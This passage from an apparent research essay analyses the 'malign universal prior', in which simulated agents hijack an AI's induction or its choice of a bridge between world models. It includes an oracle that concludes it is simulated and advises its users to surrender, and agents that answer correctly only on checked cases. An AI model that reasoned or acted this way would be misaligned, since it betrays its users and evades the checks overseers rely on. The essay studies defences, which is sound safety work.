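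The agents' reading rule is 140 bits shorter, but they need 110 extra bits elsewhere, so they lead by 30 bits, or about a billion to one. If their universe took 100 bits to describe, they would be 10 bits behind. The saving on the reading rule overlaps with the anthropic update, so adding the 10 bits that Xu allowed for the importance of the decision would count part of that saving twice.

Wyeth also sees a limit to the agents' lead. Intelligent life fills their universe, so a program that contains the laws of that universe can specify intelligence briefly, which makes the user's planet easier to find. An ordinary program could do the same by including the agents' laws only as a definition of intelligence, then searching our universe for something similar. With the figures in the table, it would need L bits for our universe, 60 for the definition, 50 to choose the machine, and some more for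 the search instruction. If the instruction takes 10 bits, the two programs are the same length. If it takes 40 or more, including the definition saves nothing and the agents keep their 30-bit lead.

Such an instruction may be hard to write briefly, because it would have to identify intelligence in a universe with different laws, and then the machines whose decisions matter. Christiano expected a related instruction, one that defines the universal prior inside itself, to be too long. Wyeth thinks the agents' universe "doesn't drastically beat out alternatives", which is hard to reconcile with a lead of 100 bits. Wyeth and Kosoy agree on the mechanism. The size of the effect depends on how briefly an ordinary program can describe the sort of place where its user would be, and neither of them estimates that length.

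The moment at which the agents interfere also adds to the description length they need. Wei Dai suggested that they could stop each simulation after interfering and start a new one from the user's latest untouched state, so that the simulations' combined weight would never fall. Wyeth replies that the moments worth interfering with have short descriptions, and fewer than 2^k descriptions are under k bits long, so such moments must become rare. A user who keeps passing through them without interference should eventually learn that she isn't in that kind of simulation, though he concedes that this could take many years.

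### An attack, or a sound inference?

Wyeth used to think "attack" was the wrong word. If the universal prior is the right way to form beliefs, and it gives a high probability to a simulation whose owners will interfere, anyone in the user's position should expect interference. The agents would have changed the user's situation without deceiving her about it.

Conversations at a conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University changed his mind. Any system that reasons about our universe is presumably part of it and runs on some brain or computer. Solomonoff induction does not include this assumption, so it assigns a low probability to its data coming from a robot's camera rather than from the middle of a star. A hypothesis that makes the camera a likely source therefore gains a great deal of weight. People who know that they are physical reasoners have much less need to explain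 where their data come from.

Wyeth compares this to an argument for intelligent design addressed to someone who believes that mind and matter are separate. According to that argument, it seems unlikely that you would be a thinking being instead of a rock, so perhaps a thinking being created the universe and takes a personal interest in you. If so, you should find out what the creator wants. Wyeth shortens this to "I think, therefore God exists." He had assumed that Occam's razor would rule out the argument and that Solomonoff induction would reject it. He now thinks that Solomonoff induction gives the argument more weight than people would, although he still doubts that a universe could meet all the requirements for an actual attack.

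On this account, the AI reasons correctly from its prior, and the prior is at fault. This criticism is less drastic than it may sound, because researchers already dispute whether the universal prior is an ideal. Sterkenburg presents Solomonoff's approach as an attempt to meet two plausible computability requirements for a universal predictor, and shows that the attempt fails.

Kosoy has a more practical reason to call it an attack. The economist Robert Aumann proved, roughly, that rational people who start from the same prior cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. On AXRP, Kosoy describes the malign prior as a failure of this kind of agreement. The AI and its user see the same evidence from different vantage points, yet the AI concludes that it is in a simulation and the user should not. Each Cartesian agent defines its prior from its own point of view, so in effect the two never had the same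 prior. Even if the AI's conclusion were reasonable for the AI, the user would be wrong to adopt its probabilities.

### The same result without the universal prior

Matolcsi centres his version on this difference in viewpoint, and at first it does not involve description length. Humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. A neighbouring alien civilisation is demanding territory. People ask the oracle how likely their president is, looking back in ten years, to approve of going to war, and how likely she is to approve of giving in. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice.

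The oracle, however, has considered the simulation argument. Briefly simulating only an oracle and its inputs takes little compute, so for every real occasion on which an oracle advises on something this important, there could be millions of simulated ones. The oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation, and that the simulators' likely motive is to influence real oracles that reason in exactly this way. It also estimates that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human values are. The simulators therefore probably want the aliens to win and will show it a satisfied president if it recommends surrender, so it does.

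As his family goes into bondage, a destitute farmer on the border asks why anyone would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that he would have a point if he existed outside the one sentence it heard him speak. The oracle has good reason to think that it is in a simulation of this type, even though the farmer has good reason to think that he is not.

Matolcsi thinks the more important error was that people asked the oracle for a probability when they needed to know what the decision was worth. Suppose the oracle puts the odds of being in a simulation at 999 to 1, and a real decision affects a million times as much as a simulated one. Multiplying each probability by its stakes gives 0.999 for the simulated case and 1,000 for the real one. Anyone who cares about the size of the consequences should then choose as if the situation were real, even while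 agreeing with the oracle that it probably isn't. By the same reasoning, Matolcsi would not have bet 100 dollars that a message would appear in the sky thanking him for his work once he finished writing his post. He thought there was a decent chance of this, but money would be worth almost nothing to him if he won.

Some commenters objected that the oracle could not know what its simulators want. If one set of simulators is as likely to reward surrender as another is to punish it, their influence cancels out. Matolcsi replies that all simulators would want people to hand power to an AI that works out the distribution of simulators' values and serves those values. Wyeth, commenting before he changed his mind about the original argument, did not believe that such considerations applied to people, oracles or Solomonoff induction. He still thought Matolcsi's version was a correct generalisation,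 and a useful one because it showed that the essentials of the argument did not depend on reliable calculations of description length.

The universal prior is needed only if the universe is infinite. There would then be infinitely many real oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so "most of them are simulated" would have no clear meaning. One remedy is to give each moment a weight that shrinks as the descriptions of its universe and of its place in that universe get longer. Matolcsi finds it intuitive to weight universes this way but calls the weighting of moments "very wacky". A friend of his who accepts the theory joked that creating the hottest object in the known universe gave us more weight by making us easier to point to.

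The length of a moment's description within its universe is the length of the pointer in a bridge rule, which Kosoy's agents try to reduce. A reader who shares Matolcsi's doubts about this length has a reason to reject Kosoy's version of the argument. The oracle version would still stand, because its simulators win by running many copies and do not need a place that is easy to describe.

Description length is therefore only part of the problem when an AI chooses a world model and a bridge rule together. Another way of weighting hypotheses could leave the AI just as exposed if it still let simulated copies outweigh the original. Description length can make the attack easier, though. Matolcsi's simulators have to outnumber the real cases, whereas under the universal prior a single simulation might be enough if its output is in a place that is simple to specify. In both versions, the agents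 gain influence because the AI is trying to predict its own future observations and so has to weigh all the places where it might be making them.

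## Does the argument still apply when both world models are already fixed?

A map between two fixed models does not predict anyone's observations. The thermostat's makers, for example, only want to know which arrangements of molecules count as a warm room. No one seems to have published a derivation of the malign prior argument for choosing such a map. The reasoning below extends the versions of the argument that deal with prediction, and its numbers are invented unless a source is named.

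### The cost of a bridge with agents in it

Let t be the length of the intended bridge for someone who has both models. The rival is a program that runs a world, shows its inhabitants a state of the new model, and takes their reply as the corresponding term of the old one. Its length has four parts:

- u bits describe the agents' world, meaning its laws and starting state.
- i bits get each input state to the agents.
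- o bits specify the output channel, where the program reads their reply.
- s bits single out a case in which the agents work on this choice and not on their other interests.

If the log of checked cases has no errors, the selection rule prefers this program to the intended bridge only when

u + i + o + s < t

and the agents answer every checked case correctly. Errors in the log help the agents if they can foresee them. The intended bridge needs 88 bits of corrections for the thermostat's ten false entries, whereas agents who reproduce the false entries need none.

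Since t is the length of the shortest program that computes the intended bridge by any means, any shorter program must differ from the intended bridge on some input. A program that satisfies the inequality must therefore be wrong about some unchecked state, and the agents may be able to choose which. But simulating honest agents is also a way to compute the intended bridge. If a world of scrupulous translators, who always give the intended answer, takes no more bits than a world of schemers, then t is no greater than the schemers' total and the inequality fails.

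### What the agents can no longer save

In prediction, simulated agents can shorten the directions to the camera. When the chooser already has both models, t includes neither those directions nor the laws of physics, so simulated agents can't make t shorter by shortening either one.

In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy and Christiano discussed a related case, Kosoy's proposed non-Cartesian agent, whose hypotheses need no bridge rules. Kosoy argued that malign hypotheses would survive this change but lose their "astronomical advantage". Only the laws of physics would be left to explain, and she asked what a malign hypothesis could explain about them that the true one could not. She allowed that an AI would have a good reason to think about simulators if a constant of nature turned out to have exactly the value that simulators like to simulate. Christiano agreed that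 the agents behind the malign hypotheses would lose one of their advantages, but thought they would still benefit greatly from the anthropic update.

With both models fixed, even Kosoy's strange constant would not help the agents, because nobody is choosing between explanations of it. The anthropic update also helps them less. In prediction it gives them a shorter way to single out one camera, but the intended bridge does not need to single anything out. It is the same translation whoever uses it, so its length includes nothing corresponding to s. Aiming only at important choices makes s smaller, but the agents' bridge still needs some extra length that the intended bridge does not.

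So the agents start at a disadvantage, which they can overcome only if the translation itself is long. Their bridge is shorter if producing someone who can work out the answers takes fewer bits than writing down how to get them.

This changes if the new model covers far more than the old one. Suppose the thermostat's makers adopt a model of the entire universe. The intended bridge must now specify where the house is, so the long directions return as part of t. The agents can then provide an alternative with shorter directions, much as they did in the prediction case. Restricting the new model to the house avoids this.

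### Getting a state to the agents

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* defines the universal prior over machines that run with no input. Such a machine can run its simulated world without intervening, and the inhabitants only have to write in the right place to influence the machine's output. But a bridge has to respond to whatever state it receives, so it needs the extra term i.

One method is for the program to pause the simulation, overwrite a region of the agents' world with an encoding of the state, and let the world continue. The program has to specify the region, the moment and the encoding. The moment must come after a civilisation exists, and the region must be one that its members watch, or they will never know they were asked a question. If the program also writes in the two models, the agents can see which translation problem they face instead of having to guess it. This makes i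 larger and s smaller.

The agents could also write their own program. The bridge would run their world, read a long string from the output channel, and execute that string on the input state. This is the same trick as exec in Xu's python^10, and on a universal machine the instruction to execute the string might be very short. The string adds nothing to the bridge's length, since the simulation produces it.

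In this version the agents never see the input. They may have aimed at this pair of models from the start, in which case s is large. Or they may send a program, in effect an artificial agent acting for them, that can examine any pair of models and decide what to do. That could make both i and s small, although the agents would have to guess what format the models will be in.

### Some worked examples

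Suppose it takes 400 bits to specify the agents' world, 150 to deliver the input, 100 to specify the output channel, and 900 to specify the agents' aim, for a total of 1,550. The 500 bits for the world and its output channel lie within Xu's range of 80 to 8,000 for the same items. The table compares the total with a long and a short intended bridge, then repeats the comparison under assumptions more favorable to the agents.

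| Invented case | u | i | o | s | Agents' total | t | Shorter bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long intended bridge | 400 | 150 | 100 | 900 | 1,550 | 2,000 | Agents', by 450 |
| Short intended bridge | 400 | 150 | 100 | 900 | 1,550 | 500 | Intended, by 1,050 |
| Short intended bridge, agents already in the new model | 40 | 150 | 100 | 900 | 1,190 | 500 | Intended, by 690 |
| The same, with easy delivery and a closer aim | 40 | 10 | 100 | 200 | 350 | 500 | Agents', by 150 |

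The agents have 450 bits to spare when t is 2,000, but they fall far short when t is 500. Even if delivery and output took no bits, u and s alone would take 1,300.

In the third case, the new model already contains agents, so the bridge needs only a 40-bit pointer to them. This would increase their lead over the long bridge to 810 bits, but they still lose to the short one because their aim takes 900 bits. In the last case, even with delivery at 10 bits and the output channel at 100, they win only if s is below 350.

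### When is the intended bridge long?

For a gas, "average the kinetic energy of the molecules" is most of what t has to cover. Other translations may be much longer.

Christiano and colleagues make the closest published comparison, though it concerns human simulators rather than schemers in another world. They consider training a reporter, the part of a system that answers questions about an AI predictor's internal state, with a penalty for complexity. They hope the direct translator would be simpler than the human simulator, because it has to specify only how each human concept appears in the AI's model, whereas the human simulator has to specify the human's entire model, how to reason with it, and how to find the observations to reason from.

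Their counterexample is a very large predictor. The human simulator's length depends on the human's model, so it stays the same as the predictor grows. The direct translator may keep getting longer, with no obvious upper bound. They imagine asking how many people are in a room when the predictor models the world as low-level physics. With each layer between the human's model and the AI's (rigid bodies, then molecules, atoms and fields), the translator may need more complex functions. They concede that this example is not very realistic and that the pattern could not continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity.

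Like the human simulator's length, the agents' total does not grow when the new model gets more tangled, because u does not grow. A sufficiently tangled new model could therefore make t larger than both. The human simulator could still be chosen over the agents' bridge, though. With both models fixed, the chooser already has the human's model, so the human simulator needs only a way of reasoning with it and a way of finding the observations. If these take 300 bits, the human simulator is shorter than both the agents' bridge at 1,550 bits and the intended bridge at 2,000.

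The bridge the agents favor has to be shorter than every other wrong bridge that passes the checks. Checking cases that would have fooled a person can rule out the human simulator, but it wouldn't rule out agents who understand those cases. Better checking could therefore prevent the ordinary failure but not the exotic one, in which agents steer the choice.

Christiano and colleagues doubt that designers will face a clean change of physics, and they expect translation to be relatively easy if that happens. They worry more about messy models that do not divide into abstractions people would recognise. They note that some of the reasoning in large language models may have no short explanation. For a sense of scale, writing out a linear map that computes one answer from 4,000 internal quantities takes 32,000 bits, at 8 bits per coefficient.

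Still, a bridge that is long when written out may have a short description. Running time doesn't add to a program's length, so a program can specify a bridge by searching for it, for example by trying every map and keeping the one with the lowest score on de Blanc's measure of mismatch. If that search finds the intended bridge, t is no greater than the length of the search program, however large the map. An ordinary program could also work out anything the agents could work out by applying a simple rule. The agents therefore help only with translations that require a kind of understanding nobody can define briefly.

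Some parts of a translation do not follow from understanding the two models. For example, the thermostat's makers draw the line between warm and cold at some temperature, and neither model need imply which one. Agents who don't know the makers' habits would have to guess, and the bits needed to guess correctly should be counted in s.

Designers can also make t smaller by translating fewer concepts, since a bridge for one concept should be shorter than a bridge for a whole vocabulary. Christiano and colleagues suggest training separate reporters for narrow kinds of question, such as which locations contain diamonds. But they expect that with a large enough predictor, even the narrow translation would need a longer description than imitating a human would.

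### Agents that the new model already contains

In a comment on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Kosoy suggested letting hypotheses use a model of physics, or even the agent's bridge rules, without a large penalty for complexity. She wanted the correct hypothesis to have a probability in the same range as the malicious ones. Fixing both world models is similar, because their contents then add nothing to a bridge's complexity. But this is true for every candidate bridge, and the contents of a rich model may include agents.

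Such a model might include the alien civilisations that Taylor imagines in her post. They live in our own universe and fill some of their galaxies with "zoos", real planets arranged to resemble those where life evolved naturally, in order to mislead a predictor that cannot tell which kind of planet it is on. That trick does not work on a map, which receives a state and only has to translate it. But if the new model covers those galaxies, it also describes the aliens, so a bridge can use them without describing the laws and starting state of another world.

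The input may also add very little to the bridge's length. It is a state of the new model, so if the agents live in that model, it is already a state of their world. The bridge can start the model from this state, run it forward and read what the agents do, without overwriting anything. However, suitable agents must exist in every checked state or appear later as the model runs.

The simulated agents could be ordinary people rather than aliens. The thermostat's new model tracks every molecule in the house, including those of the person who lives there. A bridge could run the model forward for ten minutes and answer "cold" if she puts on a sweater. This might fit the log quite well without any scheming on her part. But if she learned that the heating system worked this way, she could put on a sweater whenever she wanted more heat.

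It is unclear whether a powerful predictor would contain agents in this sense. Christiano and colleagues point out that a predictor built on simple physical laws would also need information about which starting conditions are likely, and that this would include everything it has learned about human psychology. Predictors might also learn goal-directed ways of reasoning. But Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that predicts society from unfamiliar principles about memes and never refers to any individual's beliefs or preferences. That model might contain nobody for a bridge to point to, even if its predictions about people were excellent.

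Simulated agents may already have influenced the new model if someone selected it earlier by looking for the shortest account of sensor data, because the argument about prediction applies to that selection. Kosoy raises a related possibility in the comments on Xu's post. A Cartesian agent might learn to reason about the physical world by adopting a hypothesis that is itself an agent, whose goal is to look likely as a hypothesis. She says she has not fully worked this out, but thinks it could be "out of the frying pan and into the fire". A bridge to such a model could be as short as the one in the table's last row, because the agent would already be interested in how others use the model.

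### How many checked cases would be enough?

To be chosen, the agents' bridge also has to be shorter than a plain list of answers. A list of n yes-or-no answers takes about n bits, so with 1,000 checked cases it is shorter than both the agents' 1,550-bit bridge and an intended bridge of 2,000 bits. The rule would then select something close to a list, with some trivial answer for every other state, which would be useless as a bridge but not steered by anyone.

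If the answers have no simpler pattern, a list of 1,800 checked cases is longer than the agents' bridge, so the agents win if they get every case right. The same is true with 5,000 cases. The intended bridge is safe from shorter rivals only if the checked answers take at least t bits to describe, given both world models. Since n yes-or-no answers never take much more than n bits, this requires roughly t checks or more. A 2,000-bit bridge, for example, needs at least about 2,000 checks. Even that many may not be enough, because checks of similar situations add little information.

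So the danger comes from combining a long intended bridge with a short log. The log has to be long enough that listing its answers would take many bits, but it can still leave out the states where the agents would like to answer differently. Christiano describes the same problem for prediction in his comments on Xu's post, where he writes that malign behaviour is possible if some important decisions get no feedback and the agents can recognise them. A predictor of a camera feed gets feedback from what the camera records next, but a bridge gets feedback only when someone checks it, so every unchecked state meets the first of his conditions.

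### Maps too weak to run a world

The argument assumes that a bridge can be any program. In de Blanc's corridor, if each of the five new squares must map to one of the four old squares, there are only 4^5 = 1,024 possible maps. Any of these maps can be specified in ten bits, which is too few to encode a program that simulates a civilisation.

Larger maps can also be safe from this kind of takeover if they cannot run a simulation. According to *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, sufficiently large convolutional neural networks share the universal prior's problem because they could simulate the Game of Life. These networks use the same small set of weights at every position, just as the game applies the same rule to every cell, so a short description can specify a huge simulation. Taylor also reports Christiano's view that networks without shared weights are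 probably benign, since each step of a computation needs its own correctly set parameters.

In the inequality, this makes u grow with the size of the simulation. A world of a thousand cells that runs for a million steps involves a billion updates, so at even one bit per update, u would be a billion. Every bridge in the table is far shorter than that. A map from a class this weak therefore cannot become the shortest bridge by running its own simulated agents.

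A linear bridge cannot simulate anybody, but it can still read a quantity controlled by an agent that the new model runs, such as a mark she leaves in an agreed place. Choosing one quantity from a million in the model's state takes only about 20 bits. The agent can therefore influence the bridge even though it doesn't simulate her. Restricting bridges to a weak class of maps removes the vulnerability only when the new model's state contains no quantity that an agent controls and that also fits the checked cases.

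## Is it safer to pick one shortest bridge or to average over many?

In Solomonoff's method, every program that still fits the data keeps some weight, and simulated agents gain influence in proportion to their weight. A rule that selects the shortest bridge uses only that bridge, whether it is shorter than the next by one bit or by a thousand.

### A lead of three bits

Suppose two bridges fit all the checked cases equally well. The intended bridge takes 500 bits, and one with simulated agents in it takes 503. If each extra bit halves a bridge's weight, a mixture gives the intended bridge eight ninths of the weight and the agents' bridge one ninth, while picking the shortest bridge gives the agents' bridge no weight. If the lengths were reversed, the agents' bridge would get eight ninths of the weight in the mixture and all of it if we picked the shortest.

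Even a ninth of the weight can change a decision. Say the heating system must choose between two plans. According to the intended bridge, plan A gives a 60 per cent chance of a warm room and plan B gives 65 per cent. The agents want plan A, so their bridge gives A 100 per cent and B zero. The weighted averages are 64 per cent for A and 58 per cent for B, so the system picks A. With a ninth of the weight, the agents can reverse any preference smaller than 12.5 percentage points.

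Simulated agents can influence an average much more if the goal has no upper limit. An agent that wants as many diamonds as possible might take a weighted average of the diamond counts from each bridge. A bridge with a billionth of the weight could then determine the agent's choice if it gave a large enough count for the plan its inhabitants prefer. If the agent instead picked one bridge, this one would have no effect unless it were the shortest.

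*Consistency Theorems for Discrete Bayesian Learning* (Poland, 2006) lists a third option besides averaging and taking the most probable hypothesis, drawing one hypothesis at random according to the weights. A designer who drew once would have a one-in-nine chance of installing the agents' bridge. If she drew again before each decision, the agents would control about one decision in nine.

### How many mistakes can each method make?

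Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, compare averaging over hypotheses with selecting one by minimum description length (MDL), the two-part code used here to score bridges. They predict a sequence one symbol at a time from a countable list of hypotheses, each with weight 2^(−K), where K is the hypothesis's description length. They assume that the true source of the data is on the list. They measure error by squaring the difference between the predicted and true probability of each possible symbol, then adding up these squares over all future steps.

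For the mixture, the expected total is at most K ln 2, where K is now the length of the true hypothesis. Solomonoff found this result for universal prediction. For a predictor that selects the hypothesis with the best two-part code and uses it alone, Poland and Hutter prove a limit of 21 × 2^K. (Their other variants of MDL have limits of 2, 8 and 32 times 2^K.)

| K | Limit for the mixture | Limit for selection |
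|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 21,504 |
| 20 | 13.9 | 22 million |
| 100 | 69.3 | 2.7 × 10^31 |

The selection result also covers hypotheses that predict a label for each input, whatever order the inputs come in. A bridge that takes the state of the molecules in a house and outputs "warm" or "cold" is one such hypothesis.

The gap is easy to explain when the answers are yes or no and the log has no errors. The selected bridge is never longer than the intended one, and a mistake permanently eliminates the selected bridge. At most 2^K programs have K bits or fewer (if no program is the beginning of another), so selection can make almost 2^K mistakes before only the intended bridge is left. If all the surviving bridges vote by weight instead, each wrong majority vote eliminates at least half the remaining weight. The intended bridge always keeps its weight of 2^(−K), so the majority can be wrong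 at most K times.

Poland and Hutter show with an example that selection can do nearly this badly. Take 1,024 hypotheses of equal weight, so that K is 10. The true one predicts an endless run of 1s, and each of its 1,023 rivals predicts 1s up to its own step and 0s from then on, so a different rival fails at each of the first 1,023 steps. If selection breaks ties unluckily, it always picks the rival that is about to fail and makes 1,023 mistakes in a row. The mixture gives that rival only its share of the weight, and the mixture's total error stays below 1.3.

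These rivals behave like simulated agents who answer honestly until it suits them to stop. If the intended bridge is long, many shorter bridges containing such agents might fit the log, and always picking the shortest bridge would select them one after another. Averaging over many bridges would be safer in that case, provided the agents stopped answering honestly at different times.

But the limits are less reassuring for bridges than for predictions. Both methods must be given the right answer after every step, and a bridge often gets no further checks once it is in use. The limits also count all errors equally, whatever is at stake. If the intended bridge is 500 bits long, the mixture's limit is about 347, so the one error that the agents care about could easily occur without exceeding it.

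The true source must also be on the list, and Poland and Hutter warn that MDL can fail dramatically if it isn't. For the thermostat with the uncorrected log, the true source of the labels is the sensor, so both methods would tend towards the sensor map. Poland and Hutter also consider the 2^K bound too large to be useful in practice when there are many hypotheses, though the actual error can be exponentially smaller under suitable conditions.

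### When weak rivals add up

Suppose the intended bridge takes 500 bits and there are a thousand bridges of 505 bits, each with a different civilisation inside. Each of these has 1/32 of the intended bridge's weight, so together they have about 31 times its weight, or 97 per cent of the total. If all the civilisations want the system to treat a certain unchecked state as warm, the mixture will assign a probability of 97 per cent to its being warm. Selecting the shortest bridge still gives the intended one, because each of the others is 5 bits longer.

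This is the best argument for selection, but it assumes that the intended bridge is the shortest. When many programs of similar length fit the log, which one is shortest may be largely chance. If their lengths are scattered at random, with twice as many programs at each additional bit, the chance that the shortest one contains agents is about equal to the agents' share of the mixture. Selection would then be like a single draw from the mixture, and it would give the agents full control with a probability of 97 per cent. Selection protects the designer only if she has reason to expect the intended bridge to be unusually short.

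The civilisations may also want different things, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers the objection that their influence would then cancel out. Xu replies that a hundred civilisations with equal influence could each intervene with a probability of 1 per cent, which would give each of them a hundredth of the resources on average. In a mixture, though, a civilisation that intervened while the others answered honestly would have only a hundredth of their combined weight, so the scheme would work much better if the other ninety-nine supported the one intervening. Xu also mentions more exotic arrangements, in which civilisations that cannot communicate form coalitions by reasoning about one another. If only the shortest bridge is used, the winning civilisation does not need support from the others, which have no influence anyway.

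### Many programs for the same map

Weak programs do add up under selection in one case. If many programs produce exactly the same finite map, that map must also have a short program. This follows from the coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved for descriptions that start from nothing. Bridges need the conditional version, and Vitányi (2012) supplied a written proof of it in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* after finding none in English.

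Let y stand for the two world models and f for the complete table of a bridge's answers. The combined weight of all the programs that print f when given y is

Q(f | y) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

and the theorem states that

log₂ (1 / Q(f | y)) = K(f | y)

up to a constant that depends on neither f nor y. One half of the proof is immediate, because the shortest program for f is one of the terms in the sum, so Q is at least 2^(−K(f | y)).

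For the other half, Vitányi describes a procedure that runs all programs side by side, a few steps at a time. When a program finishes, the procedure adds that program's weight to the tally for its output. It can then give every table a codeword, with shorter codewords for tables with more weight. Together, a codeword and the instructions for this procedure fully describe a table, and the instructions are the same length for every table.

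If the thousand 505-bit programs all print the same table, their combined weight is about 2^(−495), so a single program of about 495 bits plus the constant also prints it. That program would be shorter than the intended bridge if the constant were below 5 bits, which seems unlikely for a procedure that runs every possible program. If the constant were 100 bits, more than 2^105 programs of 505 bits would have to print the same table for the single program to be shorter.

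The theorem does not help agents who want different maps, because it combines only programs whose answers agree on every state. Suppose that each of the thousand civilisations answers correctly except at one unchecked state, which is different for each. Selection then compares each of their thousand different tables separately with the intended one. These civilisations would also fail in a mixture, since at least 999 of them vote for the right answer at any given state. To win a mixture, agents have to agree about the state that matters, whereas combining their weight under selection requires them to agree about the entire table.

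If such agents had shorter bridges than the intended one, averaging would be safer, because the mixture would be right at every state, while picking the shortest bridge would install one with a single error. So the better choice depends on whether the agents want the same thing, and a designer has no obvious way to find out.

Vitányi shows that the theorem fails if one starts with a joint prior over maps and world models and conditions on the models in the usual way. For it to hold, the programs must receive the models as an input. Poland and Hutter note that no exact coding theorem holds for sequences that can always continue, so the result does not apply directly to predicting a stream of observations.

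### Whose programming language?

Changing the reference machine can change each of these lengths by up to the constant c of the invariance theorem, which *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also states for conditional descriptions. The change might lengthen one of two competing bridges by c and shorten the other by c, so only a lead of more than 2c is sure to survive it. If the lead is three bits, which bridge is shorter could easily depend on which of two reasonable programming languages is used.

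For any bridge, one can even build a machine on which it is the shortest. For the agents' bridge, one can modify an ordinary universal machine so that it outputs that bridge when a program starts with 1 and runs the rest of the program as usual when it starts with 0. The new machine is still universal, but the agents' bridge now takes one bit and the intended bridge takes 501. Nobody would choose this machine except to favor the agents' bridge, but every theorem about universal machines applies to it.

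According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in algorithmic information theory deal with this by proving only theorems that hold on every universal machine. The paper likewise counts only results that do not depend on the machine as predictions of its own theory. By this standard, description length does not settle the choice between two bridges that are a few bits apart.

Predicting with a mixture is less sensitive to the choice of machine than selecting one hypothesis, at least as far as the proven limits on error go. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out that a mixture's number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence is at most a multiple of the sequence's description length, so changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. If a change of machine makes the true hypothesis 20 bits longer, the limit for the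 mixture rises by about 14, but the limit for selection becomes a million times larger.

Agents can aim at users with a favourable machine, which Xu guesses gives them an advantage of 20 to 30 bits. They can be even pickier if users pick only the shortest bridge. A civilisation then gains nothing from users on whose machine its bridge would come second, so it can work only on those for whom it would come first. In a near-tie, the user's choice of language might determine which group she belongs to.

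If one reference machine were the correct one, near-ties between bridges would have correct answers. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to rank machines by naturalness, on the idea that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate. He imagined universal computers emulating one another at random and asked how often each would appear in the long run. These frequencies would have given every computer a probability without requiring a reference machine. He proved that no such stable distribution exists over the set of all computers, and he thinks the reason for the failure suggests that every other attempt must fail too. Restricting the set of computers might reduce the dependence on the choice of machine in some situations.

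Sterkenburg allows that there may be good arguments for a "most natural" machine. But they would have to come from outside the theory, which gives no reason to prefer one universal machine over another because all of them lead to reliable prediction in the long run. He suspects that they would be arguments for a particular inductive bias, meaning an assumption about which patterns to expect. Relying on such a bias may be less of a problem for a bridge than for a general theory of induction. The thermostat's makers expect the right answer to involve temperature, so they could use a language in which averages over molecules are short to write. This would shorten the intended bridge, but probably not a bridge to a world as alien as the Game of Life.

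Defenders of Solomonoff's method often reply that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. When critics object that the universal prior is not computable, defenders point to computable approximations. Sterkenburg reports an argument that they cannot use both replies, because the approximations do not necessarily converge on the same predictions.

A less worried participant in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* proposes giving equal weight to all programs of some fixed length that finish within a time limit. Compared with any efficient predictor of description length K, this mixture makes at most about K bits' worth of extra errors. The proposal answers much of the complaint about computability. However, the mixture is still independent of the machine only up to a constant, so a lead of three bits is no more meaningful than before.

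### Choosing the machine at random

Xu suggests using the arbitrariness of the machine as a defence, by letting some very precise historical data determine which machine the user chooses. Agents elsewhere would then have to simulate that history in detail to find out whether the machine favours them. If they can't, no civilisation can tell which users' machines favour it, and Xu hopes that every civilisation will lose interest in the decision.

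He names two assumptions behind this. The first is that simulating a precise history is difficult, which may not be true in every universe, since some may have enormous computing power. The second is that the civilisations cannot coordinate. If they could, they might all agree to give the same answers, and it would not matter which of them the machine favoured.

When both models are fixed, the new model may include the historical data used for the draw. A bridge could then look up the data and show them to the agents, which would add only a pointer to the bridge's length. To prevent this, the designer would need data that neither model contains.

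The draw can also do harm, because it changes the length of every bridge. Suppose the choice of machine changes the lengths of the intended bridge and the agents' bridge independently, each by a whole number of bits from −10 to 10, with every value equally likely. An intended bridge that started three bits shorter than the agents' bridge would then lose about 35 per cent of the time, whereas it was certain to win without the draw.

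The result is different if the agents' position depended on knowing the machine. Suppose they were three bits ahead, and 26 bits of their advantage came from aiming at users with favourable machines. Without this knowledge, they are 23 bits behind, and the random choice of machine can move the gap by at most 20 bits, so they can no longer win. Choosing the machine at random is a good defence against agents who rely on picking their users, but it can turn a narrow win for the intended bridge into a loss if the agents don't rely on this. A narrower set of machines would disturb the lengths less, but it would also make the machine easier for the agents to guess.

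## Does the shortest description find the right target when the target is a person's values or judgement?

The thermostat's makers can check whether a room is warm with a second thermometer. To find out whether the occupant would call it comfortable, they can only ask her, so their checked cases are a log of her answers. A program that extends those answers to new situations will probably contain a model of someone thinking, so the makers can't protect themselves by rejecting every program with an agent inside. They need a program that models the right person in circumstances where her judgement can be trusted, and a short program may model the wrong person or the wrong circumstances.

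### Specifying a person by what she does

*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) discusses attempts to define a person mathematically through the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, that program will consist mostly of the description of the universe, so someone who finds it will have learned nothing about the person in particular.

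Such a program might also be useless for new questions. Suppose the occupant has answered 500 questions about comfort. A program can match the log by simulating the universe from its beginning, finding her, and looking up her reply to question number n. If the makers then enter a question that nobody ever asked her, there is no reply to look up, and the program returns whatever its reading rule happens to pick out. To do better, it would have to insert the question into the simulated world, perhaps as a voice in the hallway. That takes extra instructions, which the shortest program would leave out because they don't help it match the log.

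Christiano's other hazards involve agents. Those with far more computing power than the person could simulate her together with the experiment to predict what she will say. If they can also change her surroundings, they can control the result without her noticing. In the thermostat example, they could reproduce all 500 logged evenings accurately, then drug the occupant's tea on the next one. The perfectly simulated occupant would then say that 40 degrees is comfortable. An inspector who compared the simulated brain with the real one would find no mistake, because the agents changed only the tea.

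The person herself may interfere if she realises that others are trying to specify her from her behaviour, like the occupant who puts on a sweater to get more heat. Christiano thought a different measure of complexity or a more specific model of computation might remove some of these hazards, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

### A utility function from a hypothetical person

Four months later, Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) nevertheless proposed a precise goal of this general kind for an AI. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that determines what is valuable instead of a list of valuable things.

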